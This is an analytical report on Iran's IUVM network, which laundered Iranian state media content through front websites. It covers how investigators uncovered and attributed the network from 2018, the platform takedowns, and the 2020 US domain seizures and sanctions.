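# Iran's IUVM media-laundering network, from its 2018 exposure to its use of ChatGPT

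## What IUVM is and how it was discovered in 2018

The International Union of Virtual Media (IUVM) is a group of websites that republishes Iranian state messaging in many languages and supplies it to other sites. It says its headquarters are in Tehran. Its main article site, IUVM Press, copied most often from Press TV, Iran's state-run English-language broadcaster. It also took material from Supreme Leader Ayatollah Ali Khamenei's official website and from Fars, a pro-government Iranian news agency. Most of these copies did not credit the original, according to *#TrollTracker* (2018), an analysis by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Reuters exposed the group in August 2018. In 2020 the United States attributed it to the Qods Force, the foreign operations branch of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a military force separate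 from Iran's regular army that answers to the supreme leader.

A covert influence operation is an attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it or what they intend. IUVM's method was media laundering, in which intermediaries republish a state's message so that readers can't see where it came from. Attribution is the judgement of who runs such an operation. Outside investigators make it with a degree of confidence because they seldom see direct evidence, such as a payroll or a written order, and have to rely on indirect evidence.

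### IUVM by its own account

On the About page of its main site, iuvm.org, IUVM said it had launched in 2015 but did not say where it was based. It named Tehran as its headquarters only in its statute, which visitors could download. There it also listed its sources of money as donations, fundraising and unspecified "other organizations". Its stated aims included "confronting with remarkable arrogance, western governments and Zionism front activities". IUVM also referred repeatedly in the statute to "global arrogance", a phrase that means the Western powers in Iranian official language and that Khamenei had used for the title theme of a 2009 essay.

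DFRLab counted at least ten IUVM websites on 28 August 2018. IUVM Press ran articles, iuvmtv.com ran video, and iuvmpixel.com published cartoons against the United States and Saudi Arabia. Another site, iuvmnews.com, collected headlines from Press TV, Fars, the Russian state broadcaster RT, Venezuela's TeleSur and the American conspiracy site Veterans Today. IUVM also had a mobile app store. *Iran-based political influence operation* (Stubbs and Bing, 2018), the Reuters report that exposed the group, recorded material in 11 languages, including English, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi, Pashto and Azerbaijani.

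IUVM was only partly covert. Its public statute gave its location as Tehran, but IUVM Press did not tell readers that a state channel had often published the same articles a few hours earlier, or who was paying for them.

### From Liberty Front Press to IUVM

The investigation that led to IUVM began with other websites. Lee Foster, who managed the team that looked for influence operations at the American cybersecurity company FireEye, described the find in a radio interview, WLRN's *FireEye Manager Discusses How Cybersecurity Firm Revealed Propaganda Campaign* (2018). His analysts noticed social media personas who posed as left-leaning Americans but kept posting about Israel and the Palestinians. They followed the links to Liberty Front Press, which called itself an independent news site but gave no real information about who ran it. Foster's team spent two months mapping the connected accounts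 and tipped off Facebook in July, according to The New York Times' *How FireEye Helped Facebook Spot a Disinformation Campaign* (2018).

FireEye published its first findings on 21 August 2018 and the full report, *Suspected Iranian Influence Operation* (2018), two days later. The report covered six sites: Liberty Front Press, US Journal and Real Progressive Front, which were aimed at Americans; The British Left and Critics Chronicle, which posed as British; and Instituto Manquehue, which claimed to represent the peoples of Latin America. The report does not mention IUVM, but FireEye said it was still investigating other sites, including several in Arabic.

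Reuters found IUVM by reading what the six sites published. A Liberty Front Press article about the Syrian army's battlefield gains credited IUVM as its source, but the text came from two Fars stories. Stubbs and Bing then took their findings to FireEye and to ClearSky, an Israeli cybersecurity company. Both companies said technical indicators showed that IUVM was part of the same campaign. DFRLab also reviewed the material and reported that all the websites FireEye had identified reposted IUVM Press articles under IUVM's name.

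Registration and hosting records were the decisive evidence because they connected the same sites independently of the articles' wording. A credit line alone would have been weak evidence, since any site can copy from another without the other owner's knowledge.

### The technical evidence

Anyone who buys a web address leaves a name, email address and phone number in a registration record. Investigators needed archived records in 2018 because the current ones for five of the six sites FireEye investigated had become unavailable by mid-July.

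From those archives FireEye built a chain:

- On 1 May 2017 someone registered libertyfrontpress.com with an email address that had featured in 2014 advertisements for website designers in Tehran. Nineteen days later the record switched to a new address and an owner called "Alton Ryan" in San Jose, California.
- In September 2014 someone had used the designers' address to register yemenshia.com, a news site about Iran and the Arab states. The following month that record switched to a personal Hotmail address.
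- In August 2015 the same Hotmail address took over the record of gahvare.com, a Persian-language site promoting Shia Islam. For the year before that, the contact for gahvare.com had been the email address of Instituto Manquehue.

A supposedly Californian news site and a supposedly Latin American institute therefore traced back to the same few email addresses. This is good evidence of a common administrator, because names in registration records are easy to invent, but registrants have a reason to give a working email address, which is where notices about the domain are sent. The shared addresses are much weaker evidence of who was in charge. A Tehran web designer who registered domains for several unconnected customers would leave much the same trail, and the trail here does include a web designer's advertisements.

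Phone numbers helped indicate where the accounts were run from. FireEye found that eight of the eleven Twitter accounts affiliated with Liberty Front Press were linked to numbers beginning +98, Iran's country code, although most gave their location as the United States. All seven Real Progressive Front accounts had such numbers. Among 32 further accounts that posed as Americans and promoted Liberty Front Press, only five did, and the rest had no linked number. An Iranian number behind a profile that claims to be in California is a strong sign of deception and a fair sign that the operator is in Iran, but it doesn't show whether the operator is a civil servant, a contractor or a volunteer. Two of the personas also went quiet on Thursdays and Fridays, the Iranian weekend, and posted mostly during Iranian working hours, which suggests that posting was a job, though two accounts are a small sample.

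None of those phone numbers belonged to IUVM, and the case for its membership rested first on an email address. Foster told Reuters that the person who registered iuvmpress.com in January 2015 had used the same address for two sites already identified as Iranian. Stubbs and Bing did not name those sites, so readers could not check the match. Two later reports gave more registration details. Elswah, Howard and Narayanan's *Iranian Digital Interference in the Arab World* (2019) found that iuvmpress.com, iuvmnews.com and a third site, ar.islamic-sources.com, were registered with the same email address. ClearSky's *Global Iranian Disinformation Operation* (November 2018) listed an early registrant of IUVM's domains whose name also formed the Hotmail address in FireEye's chain. The name may be false, but its appearance in both places ties IUVM to the sites that FireEye started from.

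ClearSky told Reuters that several IUVM sites also shared a server, the computer that holds a website's files, with another website in the operation. DFRLab, citing the online analyst Josh Russell, named sayyidali.com as a site on the same server as IUVM. That site shared infrastructure with others in the network FireEye had identified. In its November report, ClearSky gave the main IP address (the number other machines use to find a server) as 5.9.29.230. It counted 183 domains and subdomains at that address that the operation used in 2016 and 2017.

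A shared server is the weakest of these clues on its own, because hosting companies routinely put unrelated customers on one machine. But ClearSky also found that most of the domains had used a second IP address at a different time, and unrelated customers have no reason to change servers together. Before adding a site to the list, ClearSky checked its content for copied articles, missing author names and Iranian themes. The count of 183 includes technical subdomains such as mail servers, so the number of publications is smaller.

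### How far the attribution went

FireEye had "moderate confidence" that the activity came from Iranian actors. It said it could not be more confident because influence operations set out to imitate genuine online behaviour. It thought another origin highly unlikely but could not rule that out, and it also allowed that the activity might have a different purpose or that a small share of the accounts might belong to authentic users. DFRLab's earlier *#TrollTracker* post (2018), on FireEye's evidence, similarly argued that the registration emails, phone numbers and pro-Iranian content were not conclusive individually but reinforced one another. That seems right, because a third party who wanted to frame Iran would have had to plant email records from 2014 onwards, obtain Iranian phone numbers and keep Iranian office hours.

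FireEye judged that the operation came from Iran but did not attribute it to the Iranian government, and said it had no view of the specific people or organisations involved. Foster said on the radio that people don't need a state's resources to invent a few personas and fill a website with other people's articles. Security experts told the New York Times that Iranian hackers often move in and out of government-backed contracts, some while still at college, which makes it hard to tell what the authorities have ordered.

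The platforms went further, using data that outsiders could not see. In *Taking Down More Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior*, Gleicher (2018), Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, wrote that registration records, related IP addresses and shared page administrators linked the Liberty Front Press network to Iranian state media. Google's *An update on state-sponsored activity*, dated 23 August, named the state broadcaster, Islamic Republic of Iran Broadcasting (IRIB). It cited IP addresses, domain ownership and account data that indicated "common ownership and control", and dated the effort to January 2017 at the latest. Google's attribution was the firmest of that month, but it is one of the hardest to test because the company withheld the details to avoid helping others evade detection.

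Neither company mentioned IUVM in these posts. Whether the finding about IRIB extends to IUVM depends on how strong the shared email and server are as evidence, and a shared technician would not prove that the same organization was in control. The Atlantic Council's *Iranian digital influence efforts* describes a propaganda apparatus involving several government agencies, with no clear sign of how, or whether, they coordinate.

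DFRLab said people should "definitely" regard IUVM's sites as pro-regime, given the Tehran headquarters and the steady political line. It was less certain that they were regime-linked, saying this "may well be" true and citing the statute's use of Khamenei's language and the emphasis on state messaging. The language is weak evidence, since a devoted supporter can borrow the leader's phrases as easily as an employee can. In a longer investigation that November, *How Iran spreads disinformation around the world*, Reuters could not determine whether the government was behind the sites. As late as April 2020, *IUVM Turns to Coronavirus*, by Graphika, a company that studies online networks, described IUVM as a tool for supporting the regime that nobody had yet attributed to a specific actor in Iran.

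Iran rejected the whole account. Alireza Miryousefi, the spokesman for its mission to the United Nations, called the claims "ridiculous" and part of American calls for regime change, as quoted in Reuters' *Facebook, Twitter Dismantle Disinformation Campaigns Tied To Iran And Russia* (2018), but offered no other explanation for the records. Reuters also reported that Foreign Minister Mohammad Javad Zarif later accused Twitter of closing the accounts of real Iranians, including students and television presenters. Twitter declined to comment. FireEye's caveat about authentic users allows for some mistakes of this kind, but not for Miryousefi's blanket denial.

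### The first removals

On 21 August, the day of FireEye's first publication, Gleicher announced that Facebook had removed 652 Pages, groups and accounts from Facebook and Instagram. He described them in three sets, but the numbers he listed for those sets add up to 649.

| Set | Pages | Facebook accounts | Groups | Instagram accounts | Accounts following at least one Page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
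| Liberty Front Press | 74 | 70 | 3 | 76 | about 155,000 |
| Linked accounts posing as news organisations, also involved in hacking | 12 | 66 | – | 9 | about 15,000 |
| Middle East politics, mostly in Arabic and Farsi | 168 | 140 | – | 31 | about 813,000 |

The Arabic and Farsi set, which Facebook had discovered a year earlier without FireEye's help, had the largest audience. Its operators had spent a little over $6,000 on advertising, as had those of the Liberty Front Press set. The follower totals count accounts and don't show how many people read or believed the content.

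Facebook's stated reason was "coordinated inauthentic behavior". Its *August 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2020) defines the term as groups of accounts and Pages that rely on fake accounts to mislead people about who they are and what they are doing. Such a rule lets a platform take down accounts or pages without proving that the posts were false or that a government ordered them.

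Twitter suspended 284 accounts for "coordinated manipulation" and said many appeared to originate in Iran, according to a post reproduced in Kurdistan24's *Tech giants ban malicious accounts with ties to Iran* (2018). By 27 August it had suspended 486 more, for a total of 770. Fewer than 100 of the 770 claimed to be in the United States, and these had an average of 1,268 followers each, according to a Twitter post quoted by htxt.co.za (2018). Google closed 39 YouTube channels, six blogs and 13 Google+ accounts. The relevant videos on those channels had drawn 13,466 views in the United States.

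Some of this affected IUVM. Elswah and colleagues found that one of the 770 Twitter accounts identified itself as part of IUVM and gave its location as Saudi Arabia. It was the tenth most active account in Arabic, and about a third of its tweets linked to IUVM Press. YouTube terminated the IUVM TV account after Reuters asked Google about it. But on 28 August, DFRLab found that IUVM's own websites were still running, along with Liberty Front Press and four others that FireEye had exposed a week before.

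## How Iranian state content was passed on under other names

IUVM's websites and several of the sites that used its material were still online in late August 2018, so DFRLab could compare their articles and work out who had copied whom. Typically, a state outlet (most often Press TV) published an article, and IUVM Press reposted the text and photographs without credit. A third site, posing as a local or independent outlet, then reposted the article and named IUVM Press as its source. Readers of the third site could see that the article came from elsewhere, but the credit led them to IUVM instead of the Iranian state.

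### The copying chain

On 20 August 2018 IUVM Press reproduced a message to pilgrims from khamenei.ir, the supreme leader's official website. The same day britishleft.com, one of the six sites in FireEye's report, ran the same text and credited it to "IUVMPRESS". British Left did this repeatedly, often with the line "HT IUVMPress" (short for "hat tip", an online thank-you to a source). Instituto Manquehue listed IUVM Press as an author.

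This example shows the route clearly, but it is probably only mildly deceptive, since a leader's message to pilgrims tends to reveal whose it is. Removing the source matters more for Press TV's news reports, which can pass for ordinary agency copy without the broadcaster's name. IUVM Press often cut the opening paragraph of these reports or moved it further down. Its editors may have wanted to make the copies harder to find, but the cuts also helped investigators, because a version without its opening is probably not the original. IUVM Press did occasionally name a source, so its editors could give credit when they chose to. DFRLab's examples were articles from Reuters and Al Jazeera.

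Google searches for passages from articles dated 24 August showed that IUVM Press regularly reposted Press TV's text within two hours. On 28 August, some copies appeared within the same hour as the originals.

Other articles began inside the network. On 13 August usjournal.net, which posed as an American site, published a story about Saudi Arabia banning pilgrims. IUVM Press ran the same text under a different headline on 19 August, and British Left republished it with a credit to IUVM Press. DFRLab found no earlier version, so US Journal was probably the origin. Here there was no state outlet's name to remove, but the credit made an article from one front site look as if an outside agency had supplied it.

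Credits did not always show where a site had got a story. In May 2017 IUVM Press and another site, alwaght.com, ran the same story about Britain and the Islamic State group on the same day. Fars published it a day later. Two days after that, Instituto Manquehue published it with a credit to "IUVM Press". But Instituto Manquehue's version included the opening paragraph, which IUVM Press had left out, so whoever posted it must have had another copy.

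### People and scripts

DFRLab took the new headline on the US Journal story as a sign that a person had posted it, since an automatic share would have kept the old one. IUVM Press also shortened and recapitalised a headline from rpfront.com, three days after the original appeared. Delays of several days fit manual selection better than an automatic feed, but the copies of Press TV stories that appeared two hours after the originals could have come from either.

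ClearSky found heavier editing elsewhere in the wider network. The Israeli newspaper Maariv had reported that Israel must be ready for war to stop Iran growing stronger in Syria. The copied version changed this to Israel "must go to war". Another altered headline kept an Iranian rocket attack on the Golan Heights but left out Israel's response. Changes like these require someone who understands both the language and the political purpose.

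The promotion of articles was more automated. Zannettou, Caulfield and colleagues (2018) found in *Who Let The Trolls Out?* that the Iranian accounts Twitter had suspended began using dlvr.it, a tool that posts to social media automatically, in early 2015, around the time IUVM launched. The timing doesn't prove that IUVM's staff introduced the tool, but the same accounts heavily promoted IUVM's sites. People could easily have chosen and edited the articles while software distributed the links.

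### Reuters' 71 sites

DFRLab had followed individual articles, while Reuters looked for every site it could connect to IUVM. Stubbs and Bing's *Special Report* (2018), published on 30 November, counted sites that carried stories, video or cartoons from IUVM, or that had at some point shared registration details with it. Stubbs and Bing found 71 such sites, 21 of which met both criteria.

Those 21 sites are the safest to treat as parts of one operation, because a sympathiser's site could have met the content test. Facebook removed five more pages after Reuters contacted it, but said its user data did not yet allow it to link all the sites' accounts to the Iranian activity it had found earlier.

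The registration evidence was stronger, partly because some of the details were false. Twenty-two sites gave the same non-working phone number, which also appeared in IUVM's records. At least seven gave the address of a youth hostel in Berlin, where the staff had never heard of them. Unrelated publishers might rent rooms in the same building, but they are unlikely to choose the same wrong address by chance. The pattern could still be the work of a registration agent with several customers, as with the Tehran web designer in FireEye's chain. Two sites also advertised jobs at IUVM, inviting applications from women who knew how to use social networks, which suggests a working relationship.

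The sites published in 16 languages, including Azerbaijani and Urdu, and targeted 15 countries. Ten were aimed at readers in Yemen, where Iran and Saudi Arabia backed opposing sides in the civil war. Another, Realnie Novosti ("Real News"), was for Russians. Only a couple of the sites disclosed any tie to Iran, although 17 had once listed an Iranian location, phone number or fax number in their registration records.

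ClearSky, which started from servers and registration records, counted at least 98 outlets in the same month. Arabic was the most common language, with 40 editions, followed by English with 22 and Persian with 19. The two totals are based on different criteria, and neither is a count of IUVM's own websites, of which Reuters found 11.

### Local news as cover

Sudan Today was one of the most popular sites that used IUVM's material. It had almost 150,000 unique visitors a month, according to the web analytics company SimilarWeb. It also had 57,000 followers on Facebook, where it claimed to have no political bias. Its 18,000 Twitter followers had included the Italian embassy in Sudan, and Egypt's electricity ministry had cited its work in a report.

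Much of Sudan Today's homepage was unrelated to Iran, including a daily round-up of local newspapers, Ugandan football results and reports on bread prices, which had doubled that January after the government ended subsidies. Ohad Zaidenberg, a researcher at ClearSky, told Stubbs and Bing that such a mixture provides cover for material meant to change readers' attitudes. On Sudan Today, that material included coverage of Saudi Arabia's military action in Yemen, which mattered in Sudan because its president had broken with Iran and sent troops and jets to join the Saudi-led forces. In August 2018 the site published an IUVM cartoon of Donald Trump in Saudi dress on a jet, bombing a map of Yemen. Mikail Çiftçi, the Turkish cartoonist who drew the original, said he had not given Sudan Today permission to use it.

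Checks contradicted the site's claims to be local. One of its listed addresses was a demolished house, and the Khartoum hotel where it claimed to have held an anniversary party said there had been no such event. Reuters reached four readers, none of whom knew who ran the site. One of them, Alnagi Albashra, a software developer in Khartoum who read it in the evenings, said, "You can't see that they are not in Sudan."

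Nile Net Online promised "true news" from offices in Cairo's Tahrir Square, but one of its phone numbers was 0123456789, and a newspaper seller and a policeman in the square had never heard of the outlet. It had more than 115,000 followers across Facebook, Twitter and Instagram. Egypt's state media celebrated Trump's good relations with Cairo, but when he denounced Iran at the United Nations, Nile Net Online called him a "low-level theatre actor" who had made America a "laughing stock". The text came from an article that an Iranian state television network had published earlier the same day.

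That case shows that a front site could also copy directly from a state outlet. Instituto Manquehue also copied directly from HispanTV, Iran's Spanish-language channel, according to DFRLab. Going through IUVM gave a site a named source to cite, but a site could disguise the material's origin without one.

The sites aimed at Western readers copied ordinary news from Western publishers. ClearSky listed The Independent as a source for Liberty Front Press, HuffPost's British edition for British Left, and New York magazine for US Journal. The Atlantic Council noted that none of the sites that copied content carried advertising, which makes it less likely that they did so to make money.

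### The AWDnews hoax

AWDnews, short for Another Western Dawn, had the clearest known effect of any site in the wider network, though it had far fewer visitors than Sudan Today. It published in English, French, Spanish and German and regularly shared IUVM Press articles. SimilarWeb estimated its audience at about 12,000 unique visitors a month in 2018.

AWDnews published the hoax on 20 December 2016, according to Scroll.in's *Fake news story about Israel threatening Pakistan with nuclear attack irks Islamabad*. The headline quoted Israel's defence minister as threatening to destroy Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it sent ground troops to Syria, but the first paragraph attributed the threat to a former minister, Moshe Ya'alon, as the Pakistani newspaper Dawn pointed out. Ya'alon had left office that May, according to International Business Times UK's *Pakistan defence minister issues nuclear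 threat against Israel* (2016).

Khawaja Asif, Pakistan's defence minister, believed the story. On 23 December he wrote on Twitter that Israel "forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too". Israel's defence ministry replied that Ya'alon had never said the words and that the reports were "entirely false". According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, hundreds of users had retweeted Asif's post, which he later deleted. He learned that the site was part of an Iranian operation only when Reuters contacted him in 2018.

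There is good evidence connecting AWDnews to the network. The Express Tribune reported that Foster, the FireEye analyst, called the site "part of the same operation" his company had uncovered. ClearSky found that AWDnews and many other sites in the network had used an Iranian hosting service's name server (a machine that directs visitors to a website). It also found fake profiles that promoted AWDnews articles, including one of a supposed Frenchwoman called Maria Lopez.

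The hoax is weaker evidence about IUVM itself, because the story was a fabricated threat rather than a state article with the source removed, and AWDnews belonged to the wider network rather than the IUVM brand. Asif's tweet shows that the story deceived a minister and provoked a public nuclear warning, but not that Pakistan changed its policy or that the site's operators had hoped for such a reply.

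Other people shared the sites' stories with less serious results. In August 2015, one of the World Health Organization's European departments tweeted an AWDnews article. A secretary there told Stubbs and Bing that the person who ran the account had not known about the Iranian campaign, and that the account's small following had limited the damage.

### Visits, followers and influence

Stubbs and Bing reported that the sites together had more than half a million visitors a month and that the social media accounts promoting them had over a million followers. These numbers are substantial for a network that copied much of its content, but they measure only exposure, since a visitor to Sudan Today may have read nothing but the football results.

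According to *Iranian Digital Interference in the Arab World*, the 770 accounts that Twitter suspended had about 862,000 followers, and their Arabic tweets linked to the Arabic version of IUVM Press 7,225 times. Those Arabic tweets received an average of only about two likes each. The researchers suggested that Twitter's small user base in the Arab world might partly explain the low engagement.

Zannettou and colleagues came closer to measuring influence by using a Hawkes process, a statistical model that estimates how much one event, such as a post containing a link, raises the chance of later ones. Russian state accounts were better than the Iranian ones at getting links to spread on Twitter, Reddit and Gab, a network popular with the far right. The Iranian accounts did better only on the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum. Follower counts were a poor guide to influence, since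 the Iranian accounts had a median of 392 followers and the Russian accounts 132. The researchers raised the possibility that the Iranian accounts had bought some of theirs. Even the Hawkes model measures only how links spread, and cannot show whether anyone changed their mind.

ClearSky went much further and concluded that Iran had "reached and influenced" hundreds of thousands of readers, and possibly millions. Its investigation documented websites, servers and fake profiles. This evidence supports at most the claim that Iran reached these readers, because it doesn't show what they came to believe.

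### How covert was it?

IUVM "does not conceal its aims", Stubbs and Bing wrote in August 2018, and its statute gave its headquarters as Tehran. According to the Atlantic Council, its main site, iuvm.org, also linked to dozens of "member" websites that republished Iranian propaganda.

Press TV's own readers could see that they were on an Iranian channel. IUVM Press deceived its readers by copying Press TV's articles without naming the broadcaster. British Left and Sudan Today also used false identities, and their readers had little reason to look for a statute on another website. Following a credit to IUVM would have led them to Tehran, but not to Press TV.

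In its October 2018 study of the Twitter accounts, DFRLab called the operation "covert" because apparently independent websites and accounts amplified messages associated with the Iranian regime. By that definition, an organisation can publish its address and still take part in a covert operation, as long as the people who receive its material can't tell where it came from.

The best case for a milder description came from an Atlantic Council report, which called Iran's efforts "guerrilla broadcasting" and a form of "public diplomacy under duress". Iran wanted to present its own view of events, as Western governments do through their broadcasters, and most of the content matched what its state media said openly. It was biased but seldom wholly invented. Russian operations, by contrast, often backed both sides of a dispute to cause confusion. The report argued that Iran had to hide its role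 because the United States had sanctioned the state broadcaster and foreign audiences distrusted anything labelled Iranian.

This describes the content well but defends the method poorly. If audiences discount Iranian state media, they are using the label to judge what they read, and removing it prevents them from doing so. The report itself says Iranian messaging works best when it seems to come from a neutral third party. A Western government broadcaster that publishes under its own name doesn't depend on readers mistaking the source.

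Iran has also been able to reach a very large foreign audience under its own name, which weakens the argument that it needed to use others. Official Iranian accounts on X, formerly Twitter, drew roughly 900 million views in the first fifty days of the 2026 war with the United States and Israel, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. However, the war drew unusual attention, and the think tank cautions that reach does not necessarily mean persuasion.

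A broadcaster that openly identifies itself as state media may also do covert work. *The Islamic Republic of Iran Broadcasting* (Citrinowicz, 2025) points to reports from Britain and Italy that Press TV itself had been involved in influence operations there. Much of what IUVM distributed could fairly be called "state broadcasting by other means", but readers of the last sites to republish it had no way of knowing that it came from Iranian state media.

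## Takedowns, sanctions and domain seizures

Facebook, Twitter and Google could delete the accounts that promoted these articles, but they did not control the websites that published them, which Reuters called the campaign's "backbone". Taking a website offline often requires help from law enforcement, internet providers and web infrastructure companies. David Conrad of ICANN, a non-profit that helps manage web addresses, said it was unclear whose job it was to respond to such campaigns.

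In October 2018 Facebook took down 82 more pages, groups and accounts, which had over a million followers in the United States and Britain. Yet on 30 November, 16 of the 71 sites that Reuters had found were still posting daily on social media, to a combined following of more than 700,000. An operator who loses an account and its followers still has the website, and can open another account that links to it.

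### The dispute over American web services

More than 50 of the 71 sites used two American companies: Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack and often hides where they are hosted, and OnlineNIC, a registrar (a company that sells domain names). American law does not generally hold such companies liable for what their customers publish. But since 2014, sanctions had banned supplying Iran with domain registration or with web hosting for commercial purposes.

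Cloudflare's general counsel, Douglas Kramer, told Reuters that its services did not include web hosting and that it was "comfortable that we are not in violation". OnlineNIC said that none of the sites had declared a connection to Iran in their registration details. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers sanctions, would not say whether it planned to investigate.

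Kramer's answer fits the ban on hosting, but the sanctions also ban supplying services to Iran's government without a licence, with some exceptions. In May 2019 Cloudflare told OFAC that people and organisations on the American sanctions list had used some of its products and that a few had paid, according to the law firm Willkie's *Cloud-based services company discloses possible sanctions violations* (2019). IUVM was not yet on that list.

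OnlineNIC's defence depended on its customers giving truthful information. In November 2020, FBI agent Aaron Stewart's *Affidavit in Support of Application for Seizure Warrant* listed OnlineNIC as the registrar of six domains the FBI wanted to seize. Old records for two of them, al-ahd.net and alharakah.net, gave a location in the Iranian city of Qom and an Iranian phone number. Stewart did not date those records, so they may predate OnlineNIC's time as registrar.

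### Coronavirus and a new set of accounts

IUVM was still publishing at its old addresses in early 2020, when Graphika studied its output. Until late February its videos and cartoons were mainly about the American killing of the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. Iran confirmed its first coronavirus deaths on 19 February. Five days later IUVM Press ran an article headlined "Is coronavirus an American creation?", which supported the idea with an old Soviet fabrication that American laboratories had made the AIDS virus. IUVM also praised Iran's response and thanked China for its aid. In one video it accused the BBC's Instagram page of dwelling on Iran, but the page shown belonged to the BBC's Persian service.

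IUVM Press also copied Reuters reports word for word but changed their headlines. One Reuters headline was about the lockdown of a nursing home in Washington state. IUVM Press replaced it with "US in panic amid first coronavirus death, countrywide spread". This reversed the usual method, since the text came from a reputable agency and IUVM added the slant in the headline, which is the only line most people read.

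Graphika suspected IUVM of opening three Facebook pages, an Instagram account and at least two Twitter accounts to spread this material. Graphika also examined accounts that openly used the IUVM Syria name.

| Account | Platform | Created | Followers, spring 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily news | Facebook | January 2020 | 254 |
| Ethiopianow | Facebook | February 2020 | 14 |
| Durban Daily | Facebook | February 2020 | not given |
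| @chriistophercarlos3 | Instagram | about January 2020 | 485 |
| @PressMedia9 | Twitter | February 2020 | 85 |
| @AfricaTruth1 | Twitter | January 2019 | 37 |
| IUVM Syria | Twitter | October 2018 | 1,389 |
| IUVM Syria | Instagram | not given | 1,853 |

The accounts in the study together had fewer than 5,000 followers, well over half of whom followed IUVM Syria. Graphika compared this with the roughly 200,000 followers of the Iranian accounts that Facebook removed in August 2018, and concluded that repeated takedowns had weakened the network. The conclusion is probably right, but the comparison exaggerates the decline because the 2018 figure covers the wider network and most of the 2020 accounts were only a few weeks old.

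The evidence linking these accounts varied in strength. Ethiopianow and Durban Daily appeared on the same day and once posted the same photographs of Iranian voters a minute apart. Almost every image on the Instagram account came from IUVM. Its profile picture looked like one made by a generative adversarial network, a type of AI that can produce realistic faces of people who do not exist. The resemblance alone does not prove that AI made the picture.

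Three of the accounts copied articles from AFtruth, a website aimed at African readers. The best technical clue was that AFtruth had used the same Google Analytics number as iuvmdaily.com and iuvmonline.com. Website owners put this number in their pages' code so that Google can report visits to their account. A shared number is better evidence than a shared server, because unrelated publishers have no reason to send their visitor figures to the same account. But the number does not identify the account holder, and Graphika still could not name an operator.

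### The American seizures and sanctions of 2020

On 7 October 2020 the FBI seized 92 domains. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Used by Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps* said the IRGC had used all of them for disinformation and that the investigation had begun with intelligence from Google. The department announced a second seizure on 4 November. The Iran Primer, a website of the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), lists the domains, including ten with IUVM's name:

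- **October:** iuvm.org, iuvm.net, iuvm.info, iuvmpress.com, iuvmpress.net, iuvmpress.org, iuvmtv.com and iuvmtech.com
- **November:** iuvmpixel.com and iuvm-sy.net

The FBI also seized the domains of sites that had used IUVM's material, including Nile Net Online, US Journal and AFtruth in October and AWDnews in November.

Official figures for the second seizure differ. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes 27 Additional Domain Names* (2020) gives 27 in its headline but quotes US attorney David Anderson as saying 29. The Iran Primer also lists 29, the number Stewart requested in the affidavit. The department did not explain the difference.

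A domain seizure redirects a website's address but leaves its files in place. Each domain ending, such as .com, has one registry, a company that keeps the master record of where each address leads. Verisign runs .com and .net, and Public Internet Registry runs .org, both from Virginia. The court order required them to redirect the addresses to a government server, which showed visitors a seizure notice, and to lock the records against changes. Because the registries were in the United States, using a foreign registrar, as iuvmpixel.com did, gave no protection against seizure.

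The legal basis for every seizure was sanctions law, which bars American companies from serving Iran's government or the IRGC without a licence. The ban covered even .com addresses, for which Verisign charged $7.85 a year. Stewart argued that the buyers had concealed the IRGC's role and that the companies could not have sold them the domains had they known. The domains were therefore traceable to an offence, and the government could confiscate them.

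The department also invoked the Foreign Agents Registration Act against four domains in each seizure. This law requires people who try to influence American policy or opinion for a foreign power to register with the government and label their material. These domains included US Journal and AWDnews, but none of the IUVM domains.

On 22 October, between the two seizures, OFAC sanctioned IUVM under an executive order on election interference. *Treasury Sanctions Iranian Entities for Attempted Election Interference* described IUVM as "owned or controlled" by the Qods Force. It also said that IUVM had posted conspiracy theories about COVID-19 and had helped the Bayan Rasaneh Gostar Institute, which it called a Qods Force front company, to reach Americans. The sanctions froze any property IUVM had under American jurisdiction and generally barred Americans from dealing with it. This settled much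 of the 2018 dispute in IUVM's case, since any American company that knowingly served it without a licence would now be dealing with a sanctioned organisation.

The legal notice is less definite than the press release about IUVM's connection to the Qods Force. OFAC (2020) cited a clause that covers ownership or control but also applies to anyone who has acted, or claimed to act, for the Qods Force, even indirectly, so a contractor could qualify. OFAC sanctioned the IRGC, the Qods Force and Bayan Gostar for involvement in election interference, but IUVM only for its connection to the Qods Force.

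### What evidence did the government publish?

The Treasury published its conclusion about IUVM without the evidence. Stewart's affidavit gives more detail, most of it from Cloudflare, whose records show which user accounts had access to which websites. One account had access to 23 of the seized domains, 14 in the first seizure and nine in the second. One of the nine was iircenter.net, the site of an Arabic-language research centre. The email address on the site's Cloudflare account began with "iuvmdev", and someone had used the same address to register iuvmdaily.com and iuvmdaily.net.

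Logins to iuvmpixel.com came from two Iranian IP addresses, one of which also appears in the records of two other seized sites, farhang-press.com and roushd.com. Internet providers can assign one address to several customers, so that match is only suggestive. The shared Cloudflare user number is much stronger evidence, because managing a site through Cloudflare requires access to its account. With these records, the case for common management is considerably stronger than it was in 2018.

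The public case for Qods Force control is much weaker. The published copy of the affidavit has blank spaces, apparently redactions, at several points where it asserts that the IRGC ran particular domains. The affidavit cites the Treasury's designation for IUVM's link to the Qods Force and adds no evidence of its own.

The FBI had found well over 1,000 domains, email addresses and social media accounts in the wider network, and Stewart thought it unlikely that any Iranian group without state support could pay for such an operation. The scale is evidence against a few volunteers having run it, but it doesn't show whether the Qods Force or another Iranian agency was responsible.

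The clearest trace of a particular institution points to the state broadcaster Press TV rather than the Qods Force. American Herald Tribune, one of the sites in the second seizure, paid Americans to write for it. In September 2020, someone using an IP address in an Iranian block named "presstv-ir" logged in to an email account that had been used to register the site. The login suggests a connection to Press TV and is consistent with what Facebook and Google had said about state media in 2018. Press TV and the Qods Force may have worked together, and the US government may have had good secret evidence, but its published evidence supports a link to the Iranian state better than it supports control by the Qods Force.

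### Free expression and the demand for disclosure

The October seizure also worried some Americans. Techdirt's *DOJ Seizes Domains, Claiming They Pushed Iranian Disinformation* (2020) warned that it could backfire and asked whether Americans would want foreign governments to seize the assets of Voice of America, the US government's broadcaster.

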